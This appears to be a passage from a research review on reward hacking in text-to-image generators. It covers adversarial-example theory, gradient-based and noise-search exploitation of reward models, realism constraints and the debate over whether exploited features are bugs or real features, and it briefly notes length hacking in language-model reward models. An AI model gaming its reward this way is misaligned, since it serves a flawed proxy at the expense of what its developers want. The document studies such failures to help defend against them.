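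Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of networks, the Euclidean length of the input gradient does not depend on d at the start of training, as the table above assumes. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and the exact architecture makes almost no difference.

Training could undo this, so they also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs, and on copies enlarged to up to 256 × 256 by duplicating pixels. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries still grew in proportion to √d, and so did the networks' vulnerability. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, weakened the dependence on d. Strong enough adversarial training removed it, but accuracy had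 already begun to fall at that strength.

The gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, and this gap grew with √d too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from their training data, networks may return to the large gradients they had before training. A generator's outputs are also outside the reward model's training data, so the reward model's gradients may be larger on them than on the ranked images.

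*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) examines how far an input has to move to flip the sign of a network's output. The networks have random weights, a single output, and d-dimensional inputs of length √d. The output and the gradient both have a size of around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. One gradient step therefore flips the sign with high probability, and the length of that step stays roughly constant as d grows. For an input of length 128, like the image latent, a step of length 1 is less than 1% of the input's length. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other activation functions.

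Bubeck and colleagues note that, for ReLU networks, the same proof works with one fixed direction for every input. Pathwise training probably favours such shared directions, because one set of weights produces every picture. But a random network's output has no meaning, so flipping its sign shows that the network is sensitive, not that it has made a mistake.

### Would a better evaluator escape?

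The results so far concern particular kinds of network. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) derive a limit that applies to every classifier. They treat images as points in a cube of side 1 with d dimensions. Suppose a class of images is nowhere more than U times as dense as a uniform spread over the cube, and the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

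1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The exponent includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). If U is 1 and ε is 2, the probability is more than 99.9999%. A distance of 2 is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 887 for a 512 × 512 colour image. In high dimensions, if a region occupies at most half the cube, almost all of it lies very close to the region's boundary.

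Real images, however, are far from uniformly spread, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that image classes occupy at sizes from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96, and found that it shrinks at least exponentially with the number of pixels. U then becomes so large that the formula gives a probability below zero, which guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore does not rule out a robust evaluator of real images, though it does not show how to train one.

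Existing classifiers become easier to fool as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three sets of pictures, each at four sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed for an attack to succeed on 90% of images. For the most robust network at each size, the needed change fell about 6-fold to more than 20-fold between the smallest and largest sizes. The number of pixels grew 39-fold, so the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if vulnerability grew exactly as √d.

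Individual networks varied more. For ResNet-50 without a defence, the required change fell about 8-fold on photographs of food and about 130-fold on identifying which image generator made a picture, so the square root is only a rough guide. Some of the effect may come from the task. The researchers suspect that vulnerability grows faster where a classifier relies on weak cues. They leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

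A policy has to push the score in a particular direction, so its task is closer to an attack that aims for a chosen label than to one that accepts any wrong label. In these experiments, aiming for a chosen label took larger changes to the images, but the difference was modest and shrank as image size increased.

### Extra pixels and extra freedom

Tanay and Griffin (2016) reject the argument from dimension in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that adding pixels can also increase the scores of ordinary images. If the score and the attack's effect on it grow at the same rate, the attack becomes no more powerful.

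They trained a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then at 200 × 200. To fool it on 99% of the digits, they needed changes with a vector length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The vector length of the images also grew about sevenfold, so the changes were about equally visible. In a second example, images of 100 × 100 pixels had random noise on the left and a solid black or white area on the right. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, and following its gradient turned black into white, which is a real change of class. So linearity and 10,000 input dimensions are not enough, even together, to produce an adversarial example.

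Whether this objection succeeds depends on how the colour values vary together. Suppose a linear score on a 512 × 512 colour image has a gradient of length 1, with entries of equal magnitude. Suppose also that each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.25 across natural images, and that an attacker changes each one by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by 887/255, or about 3.5. If the colour values vary independently, the scores of natural images have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the attack raises the score by 14 standard deviations. If all the colour values rise and fall together and all the weights are positive, the standard deviation is 222, and the same attack raises the score by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

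Dimension therefore helps an attacker most when the gradient contains patterns that natural images rarely contain. Tanay and Griffin's digit classifier had smooth weights that looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. They observe that the changes needed to fool GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, are mainly high-frequency patterns with no visible meaning. If reward models resemble GoogLeNet in this respect, the objection only partly applies to them.

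Shafahi and colleagues increased the number of pixels in the handwritten digits without changing their content by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that the smallest change able to fool every possible classifier becomes b times as long, measured as a vector. The image vector also becomes b times as long, so the change stays the same size relative to the image. Ordinary classifiers nevertheless became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. A classifier could average each block and ignore any differences inside it, but the training images contain no such differences, so training doesn't teach it to do this.

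They argue that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions, about as many as CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Yet classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

A generator that could produce only blocks of identical pixels could not exploit a reward model's sensitivity to differences within a block, because its filter J Jᵀ would remove that part of the gradient. What a generator can exploit therefore depends on how many directions it can move its output in and how much of the input gradient lies in those directions. For example, a generator that adjusts a latent of 16,384 numbers cannot set 786,432 colour values independently.

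Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much such a restriction protects a classifier. They let an attack change an image in only k randomly chosen directions out of d. With a limit ε on the total length of the change, the success rate depended almost entirely on

ε√(k/d)

so an attacker with a quarter of the directions needs changes twice as long. On ResNet-50, with 150,528 input dimensions, the success rate dropped markedly only when k was below about 10% of d. The latent has 1/48 as many numbers as the full image. If it gave access to random directions, a generator would need changes about seven times as long as an attacker with full control of the pixels, which delays exploitation but does not prevent it.

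A pretrained generator's directions are far from random, and Godfrey and colleagues caution that specially chosen directions can make attacks more successful than random ones. Other directions could make attacks less successful. We can't tell which kind a pretrained generator has by counting dimensions.

### How long does a linear score stay linear?

The √d gain also assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate throughout a step. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and its slope can change wherever two regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version lie in different regions, and that an attack crosses more boundaries than a move in a random direction. If linearity alone explained adversarial examples, the two images should lie in the same region, and the paper concludes that its results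 falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the size of the gradient very closely predicted their networks' vulnerability, even to attacks of many steps. The two findings are compatible if the slope changes only a little at most boundaries, because a path can then cross many of them and remain nearly straight. The random networks of Bubeck and colleagues behave roughly like this over short distances, but their output may be very complicated over distances comparable to the length of the input.

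Training can move a picture that far. Because it computes a new gradient at every step, its advantage over random search only requires the score to be nearly linear within each step. Multiplying the first step's gain by the number of steps would still predict the final score poorly. Where the score is very uneven, the gradient may also be a worse guide than the scores of widely separated samples. High dimension would then hurt sampling-based training less than the formulas above imply.

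A brief search found no experiment that varies the number of output dimensions and measures how quickly a policy hacks its reward. The claim that more output dimensions speed up reward hacking under pathwise training is therefore an inference from the mathematics and from attacks on classifiers.

The closest experiment is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which compares policies of different strength on nine combinations of a task and a flawed reward. It mainly varies the size of the policy network and varies the set of available actions only as a check. Stronger policies tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the nine combinations, the true reward dropped suddenly once the policy passed a certain strength. A larger set of actions might contribute to this by including more ways to exploit the flawed reward, even without an input gradient.

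A more direct test would use the same reward model and generator throughout, restrict training to random sets of directions, vary the number of directions in each set, and compare pathwise with sampling-based training on each set. Comparing robot arms with image generators is a poor substitute because they differ in their evaluators, training data and policies as well as in the number of outputs.

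## Does a pretrained generator keep its outputs realistic?

A pretrained generator keeps its outputs realistic only up to a point. Static is probably hard for it to produce at first, but pathwise training changes its weights, and enough training can make it easy. The reward model also makes errors on pictures that the generator already produces, and staying close to the pretrained generator doesn't protect against those errors.

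### Moving along the manifold and away from it

Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. Researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, which they call the manifold. Making the light in a photograph slightly warmer moves it along the surface to another realistic image, while adding independent noise to every pixel moves it off the surface. At a realistic image, the input gradient u therefore splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

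u = u(along) + u(across)

Off-manifold exploitation raises the proxy score through u(across) and produces images unlike those the reward model was trained on, while on-manifold exploitation raises it through u(along) and produces realistic images that the reward model overrates.

Ratings of realistic images determine only the part of the gradient along the manifold. Suppose an output is two numbers, x and y, and every rated output lies on the line y = 0. The true objective is x − y², and the learned score is x + 5y. On the line both equal x, so the learned score fits the ratings perfectly. Because y is zero in every rated output, the weight on y doesn't affect the fit, and training leaves it at its random starting value, here 5.

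The input gradient is (1, 5) everywhere. One step of plain gradient ascent from (0, 0), with a step size of 0.1, leads to (0.1, 0.5). The proxy score rises by 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6, while the true objective changes by 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15. A step using only the gradient's component along the line would have raised both by 0.1.

With very small steps, the true value improves at first. Once the step sizes add up to t, the output is (t, 5t) and its true value is t − 25t². The true value peaks at t = 0.02 and drops below its starting point after t = 0.04, while the proxy score rises throughout. So overoptimization can happen even if the evaluator makes no errors on realistic outputs.

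*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a neural network classifier's input gradients can also change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss.

A pretrained generator helps by making y harder to move. Suppose its output is (a, 0.1b), where a and b are its weights. The filter J Jᵀ then multiplies the second entry of the gradient by 0.01, and the first step takes the output to (0.1, 0.005). The proxy score rises by 0.125 and the true objective by almost 0.1. But the small errors build up, so the true objective peaks after 2,000 steps and is back at zero after 4,000, when the proxy score has reached 500.

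Keeping y at exactly zero would solve the problem here only because the learned score is correct everywhere on the line y = 0. Suppose instead that x is the strength of a picture's colours, people like pictures best at x = 2, and all the rated pictures have x below 1. A linear score fitted to those ratings keeps rising beyond x = 2, so an optimizer can raise the score by making the colours garish while y stays at zero.

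### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold. To know where the manifold was, they wrote a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and changes of size and slant. They trained classifiers on these letters and attacked them by changing pixels. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the closest image of that letter in that font that the program could draw. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold. They got similar results for handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

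On-manifold errors exist too. Stutz and colleagues searched for them in images of handwriting, clothing and faces by changing the input of a generator trained on each class, instead of changing the pixels directly. These errors were significantly harder to find and involved meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

The researchers also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the classifier's error rate on new images, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. If reward models behave the same way, collecting more ratings of realistic pictures would correct on-manifold errors but not off-manifold ones. However, the experiments used small classifiers and small images, and the link between on-manifold attack success and error rate was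 weaker for images of clothing, where the generators approximated the manifold less well.

Restricting an optimizer to realistic images should therefore help a lot, because it blocks the directions where errors are easiest to find and where more data does not remove them.

### Searching for better noise

One way to impose such a restriction is to freeze the generator's weights and optimize its noise input z instead. If N = ∂x/∂z is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the noise, a small ascent step changes the picture by

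Δx ≈ η N Nᵀu

This has the same form as the formula for a weight step, but N contains only changes the generator can already make by starting from different noise. In the example above, a generator with the output (z, 0) would stay on the line however long the search lasted.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used this idea for feature visualization in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Gradient ascent on the pixels had produced unrecognizable images, so they optimized the input code of a generator trained to reconstruct photographs from such codes. The resulting images look almost real, which shows that a classifier's gradient does point partly toward real objects.

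The realism depended on restricting the codes. Nguyen and colleagues clipped each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs, which substantially improved the images. They also chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was.

To check whether the realism came only from the generator, they trained three more classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The alterations were cutting photographs into quarters and reassembling them in random order, swapping the colour channels, and blurring. For the altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details. The images therefore reflect what the classifier learned, which is useful for feature visualization. The result is less reassuring for reward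 models, because a frozen generator trained on ordinary photographs could still make unrealistic pictures when such pictures activated a unit more strongly.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, optimize the noise of image generators that need only one denoising step. They argue that a well-calibrated generator with frozen weights should not exhibit reward hacking if the noise stays close to its original distribution. To keep it there, they add this term to the score, where d is the number of entries in the noise:

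(d − 1) log|z| − |z|²/2

For the latent of 16,384 numbers, the term is largest when the noise has a length of about 128, which is typical of a random draw. The term does not restrict the noise's direction. For example, noise in which every entry equals 1 has a length of exactly 128, but a random draw would practically never look like that.

As further safeguards, Eyring and colleagues stop after 50 steps, limit the size of the gradient and combine four evaluators. With these in place, the pictures did improve. The generator SD-Turbo's score rose from 0.49 to 0.62 on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector instead of a reward model. In a user study, the new pictures won 77% of comparisons with SD-Turbo's original ones. Maximizing ImageReward alone made colours match the prompt more often but slightly lowered a separate aesthetic score, while maximizing all four evaluators together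 improved both. Eyring and colleagues avoid searching for the highest-scoring noise because they want to prevent adversarial samples. Their results therefore support freezing the weights only in combination with early stopping.

Other searches with frozen weights did hack the reward. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which also penalizes unusual noise but adjusts the noise at every denoising step. Given a prompt for a picture of a fly and an aesthetic score to maximize, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. With a reward for darkness, it produced an almost black picture without the white cat in the prompt. Zhai and colleagues prove that similar noise inputs can lead to very different distributions of pictures, so limiting the noise does not limit how much the pictures can change.

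The paper's own method instead penalizes changes in the distribution of pictures. This lowered the reward, but human raters chose its pictures in 80.3% of comparisons with methods like DNO.

A picture can be dark or lack the fly and still look realistic, so these failures may be partly on-manifold. But *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that DNO also adds unnatural noise patterns to textured areas as the search continues. It attributes these patterns to the gradient's steepest directions, which add high-frequency noise instead of changing the picture's overall content.

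A frozen diffusion model can produce such patterns because its input noise has as many entries as the latent it generates. When sampling takes many small steps and adds no randomness, the mapping from noise to latent is nearly reversible, so some input noise will produce almost any latent, including one full of static. Pretraining only makes it likely that typical noise leads to a realistic picture.

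### Guiding each denoising step

Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, also leaves the generator's weights alone. At each denoising step, the sampler adjusts the diffusion model's noise estimate ε using the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the desired class c:

ε̃ = ε − wσ ∇ log p(c | z)

Here z is the current noisy image, σ is its noise level, and w sets the strength of the guidance. The classifier's gradient moves the image toward the class, and the diffusion model's estimate moves it toward realistic images.

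Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that guiding a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients can be interpreted as an adversarial attack on that classifier. This would undermine the usual evidence that guidance works, because the Inception score and FID, two standard measures of image quality, both depend on an image classifier. Guided images might score well because they fool the classifier used in these measures.

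To test whether good scores require attacking a classifier, Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. Their method guides sampling with the difference between the diffusion model's noise estimates with and without the class label. As they increased the guidance strength from 0 to 4 on 64 × 64 images, the Inception score rose from 53.7 to 260.2. FID, for which lower is better, improved from 1.80 to 1.55 at a strength of 0.1 and then worsened to 26.2. Classifier guidance gives a similar trade-off. High scores are therefore possible without attacking a classifier, though classifier guidance may still work partly as an attack.

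Saturated colours and less varied pictures are common signs of reward hacking in image generators. But strong guidance without a classifier also produced them, so they are weak evidence that a generator has followed an evaluator's gradient.

*NatADiff* (2025) uses guidance to deliberately attack a classifier. Stronger guidance fooled the classifier more often and made the pictures less varied. The paper concludes that the attack relies on the same mechanism as ordinary classifier guidance.

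But some classifiers' gradients are too erratic to steer a generator even toward adversarial images. *GradCheck* (2024) compares guidance by a robust and a non-robust classifier, and tests each classifier on the images it guided. The robust classifier assigned its images to the intended class over 80 percentage points more often than the non-robust one did. The non-robust classifier's gradient was less consistent from one denoising step to the next, so its contributions may have cancelled out or disappeared during the process. When this happens, the images stay realistic, but guidance doesn't improve them.

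### Changing the weights

Pathwise training changes what the generator makes from typical noise. For example, a generator might output (z, b), where z is the noise and b is a weight that starts at zero. A search over z never leaves the line y = 0, but one training step with a step size of 0.1 changes b to 0.5 and moves every output off the line. A penalty on unusual noise does not increase, because the noise is as typical as before.

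Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the trained generator close to the original. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty slows reward growth, but that runs with and without it show similar hacking at comparable rewards. The comparison is qualitative, but it fits the example in which a generator that rarely moves y delays the decline without preventing it.

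The changes may be mostly in fine detail. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge?* that the late denoising steps change little of a picture's structure, so optimizing preferences at those steps mainly amplifies local details. Pathwise training may be especially prone to this because ReFL and DRaFT-K backpropagate only through late steps. The high-frequency noise that ReFL sometimes adds to pictures would be one example.

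### Flaws the generator already produces

Reward hacking can also involve flaws that are much closer to ordinary pictures than static is. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps. They used reinforcement learning on scores, without the reward model's gradient, and repeated the experiments on versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compared four rewards:

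| Reward | What it measures | Typical pictures after training |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Vivid, over-saturated colours and less accurate objects |
| GDino | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt asks for | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Whether a fine-tuned multimodal language model judges that the picture matches the prompt | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
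| HPS + GDino | Both of these | Still over-saturated and unrealistic |

Each reward mainly improved the measures most similar to it. Training on GDino or ORM lowered human preference and aesthetic scores, while training on HPS made the images match their prompts less closely. In the smaller model, scores from the HPS run began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate improvements.

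Under all four rewards, the images often contained distorted or duplicated objects. Hong and colleagues describe misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward models penalize such flaws, they collected 202 pairs of images, one flawed and one flawless, for the same prompt. The accuracy column counts a tie as half a correct answer.

| Evaluator | Flawless image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
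|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

Random guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. HPS is indistinguishable from guessing, and Aesthetic Score is more than two standard errors below 50%. ImageReward did about as well as it does on ordinary comparisons (65.1%), although an extra limb should be easier to judge than a matter of taste. ORM and GDino mostly gave both images the same score, so a generator trained on either gains little from avoiding the flaw. If these pairs are representative, a generator trained on Aesthetic Score might even gain from adding the flaw.

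It is less clear that training made the flaws more common. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the realism of pictures before and after training. For the smaller model, realism rose from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48 under all four rewards. For the larger one, it fell from 0.55 to 0.47 under HPS and to 0.52 under GDino, but rose slightly under the other two. Scores from a detector they built for such flaws did not meaningfully improve during training for either model, so training may have improved other aspects of the smaller model's pictures and left existing flaws in place. By GPT-4o's ratings, only the larger model's HPS and GDino runs show clear reward hacking, though GPT-4o may overlook some flaws.

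Training never used the input gradient, so the flaws can't have come from following it. The generator only had to produce them occasionally, and the reward had to give little or no penalty for them.

### What a realism constraint can stop

The KL divergence gives a rough idea of which exploits a penalty for departing from the original generator can prevent. Suppose that 10% of the original generator's pictures for a prompt have garish colours, and that training makes the generator produce only those pictures, in the same proportions as before. The KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. If training instead makes the generator produce only a kind of static that the original would produce once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ pictures, the divergence is about 2,300.

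A moderate penalty can therefore prevent static while barely discouraging garish colours. It also does little to discourage missing objects, overly simple scenes and extra limbs if the original generator already produces them fairly often. A penalty strong enough to prevent those changes would also prevent most improvements, because making good pictures more common increases the divergence just as much as making garish ones more common by the same amount.

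Preventing on-manifold exploitation therefore requires a better score. Hong and colleagues turned their flaw detector into an additional reward, ArtifactReward, which uses a multimodal language model to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic search had refined the model's prompt on about 200 images. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 for the smaller generator and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the larger one, but lowered aesthetic ratings somewhat. ArtifactReward was 80% accurate on the 202 pairs but scored the flawed image higher in 39 of them, so a generator trained on it would still have errors to exploit.

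## Do the exploited features really predict human preference?

A reward model might overrate fine texture because sharp, detailed pictures won more comparisons. Other reward models trained on similar ratings would then probably overrate it too. Or the model might overrate texture because of an accident in its own weights, in which case other networks would probably have different errors. Researchers have argued about both possibilities for adversarial examples since 2019, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

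### Patterns that predict a label but are easy to reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) claims that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really predict the label. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier uses any pattern that improves it, whether a dog's tail or a texture too faint for a person to notice. An attacker can change the classifier's prediction by altering that texture, without visibly changing the image.

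They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over natural images. With two classes, the label y is 1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over natural images. It is γ-robustly useful if

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where δ is any change the attacker may make. A non-robust feature is useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more, so small changes can make it point to the wrong class on average.

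Suppose a faint pattern shifts each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image by 0.01, in one direction for dogs and the other for cats. Everything else in the image acts as independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding up the values, with signs that match the pattern, gives a signal of ±31 and noise with a standard deviation of 14, which identifies the class 98.7% of the time. Changing each value by 0.02 against the pattern reverses the signal, and E[y · f(x)] drops from 0.91 to −0.91.

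Ilyas and colleagues also work out a case that shows which features a step along the input gradient changes most. If two classes have Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, the best classifier uses the score xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, whose input gradient is Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose colour has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while an independent fine pattern has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Both means are one standard deviation from zero, so the two features predict the class equally well, but the gradient is (1, 10). A step of 0.1 times the gradient moves colour by 0.1 standard deviations and the fine pattern by 10, and 99% of the gain in score comes from the fine pattern. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on the predictive features that vary least in natural images, and soon takes them far outside their natural range.

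### Learning from mislabelled images

To test whether adversarial changes contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues made adversarial changes to every image in a training set so that an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. For example, a picture of a dog that the classifier now labelled a cat went into the new training set as a cat, although people could still see a dog. The researchers trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

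| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, target label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, same target label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the classifier must have learned something from the attacks that also holds for natural images.

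With random labels, part of that accuracy could come from visible features. Goh (2019) points out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that an attack can add faint traces of a robust feature, and estimates that such traces explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed labels rule this out. If every dog is labeled "cat", a faint trace of cat cannot outweigh the visible dog, so a classifier that relied on robust features would call real dogs cats. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed labels is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% with random labels.

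This would also explain why an attack on one classifier often fools another, since networks trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images they had altered to fool a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary classifier with that architecture.

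### Errors that belong to one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that other adversarial examples contain no useful features. He trained one classifier f to attack and ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, with the same architecture but different starting weights. His attack minimizes

L(f, x, target label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

where L is the classifier's loss. The result has to fool f while the other ten still give the right answer. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255 per colour value:

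| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the classifier under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on natural images after training on the attacked ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last row shows the fixed-label experiment repeated with Nakkiran's attack. The new classifier learned the visible features instead and gave real images the shifted label 75.9% of the time.

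He also built a task with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense: telling all-black images from all-white ones. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. He then added pixel noise, gave 10% of the images the wrong label, and trained a ResNet18 until it fitted nearly all of them. A change of 0.01 per pixel fooled this network on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the classifier was robust.

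Nakkiran considers the formal definition of non-robust features empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. The score x + 5y from the earlier example is such a counterpart. It equals x wherever y is zero, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though y predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such features, but their experiment excludes them, because a new classifier would learn nothing about x from an attack that changed only y.

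In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples are features. As long as some are, fixing a network's bugs will not eliminate them. They also see Nakkiran's results as support for their account of transfer, since the attacks that didn't transfer were also useless for training.

### Where the dispute stands

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist and measure how common each is. They repeated the mislabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the change affected four more networks trained in the same way from different starting weights. They call an adversarial example a bug if the change hardly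 affects these other networks.

When the attacker could change each colour value by 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks affected the other networks by less than a low threshold. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Bugs apparently need smaller changes than shared features do, but when larger changes are possible, the gradient mostly leads to shared features.

The bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time. This suggests pathwise training favours shared features, because its changes are large and have to work on many pictures. However, Crawford and colleagues started from natural images and limited each change. A generator can move much further, to places where networks trained on the same data may disagree more.

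They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights. It reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from about 40% to 16%. But a change of about 0.013 per colour value was still enough to manipulate the shared features, the same as without sharpness-aware minimization. After adversarial training, it took 0.051. If reward models behave the same way, training them with sharpness-aware minimization would reduce accidental errors but leave the exploitable regularities in place.

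Others doubt that non-robust features are really features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary classification and three methods that need no labels. They then measured how well each network's internal representation supported classification, relative to training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four methods was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Two reward models trained on comparisons might therefore share a shortcut that a differently trained evaluator would not have.

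A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with those of 999 others. If an attacker changes each of the others by 0.01, choosing the signs so that the interference adds up, the feature's measured value rises by 999 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1, although the feature is absent. Natural images rarely activate so many features in a combination that adds up this way.

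*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled in small networks as superposition formed, but leaves open how much this explains in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, they tested only whether changing robustness affects superposition, and found that adversarial training did change the amount of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that a formula linking attacks to superposition does not by itself establish the cause.

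Superposition makes it harder to distinguish bugs from features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the data constrain how networks arrange their features, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks could then share an error even if the exploited pattern predicts nothing.

### From labels to ratings

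For a reward model, comparisons replace labels. Let y be 1 if people prefer picture A and −1 if they prefer picture B. A feature is then useful if

E[y · (f(A) − f(B))] > 0

The average covers only pictures that people compared, so saturation can be useful in this sense even if people dislike garish pictures.

Saturated colour is probably a robust feature in the formal sense, because a tiny change to each pixel cannot make a dull picture garish. An attacker limited to invisible changes could do little with it, but a generator can make visible ones. Fine detail is more like the low-variance pattern in the Gaussian example. If a reward model relies on it, following the input gradient can push it out of its natural range within a few steps, unless the generator's filter J Jᵀ damps the change. Both features may predict ratings among ordinary pictures, but they stop doing so when training goes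 too far.

Length is a familiar example in language models. Longer answers often get better ratings, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how length can become a persistent target unless developers separate it from content quality.

Some developers try to stop an image reward model from relying on such cues. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. During training, the developers randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise to the pixels, which made these properties less reliable predictors of the votes. They still added a separate penalty for reward hacking they had observed. If people really do like colour, the random changes also remove some accurate information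 about their preferences from the reward model.

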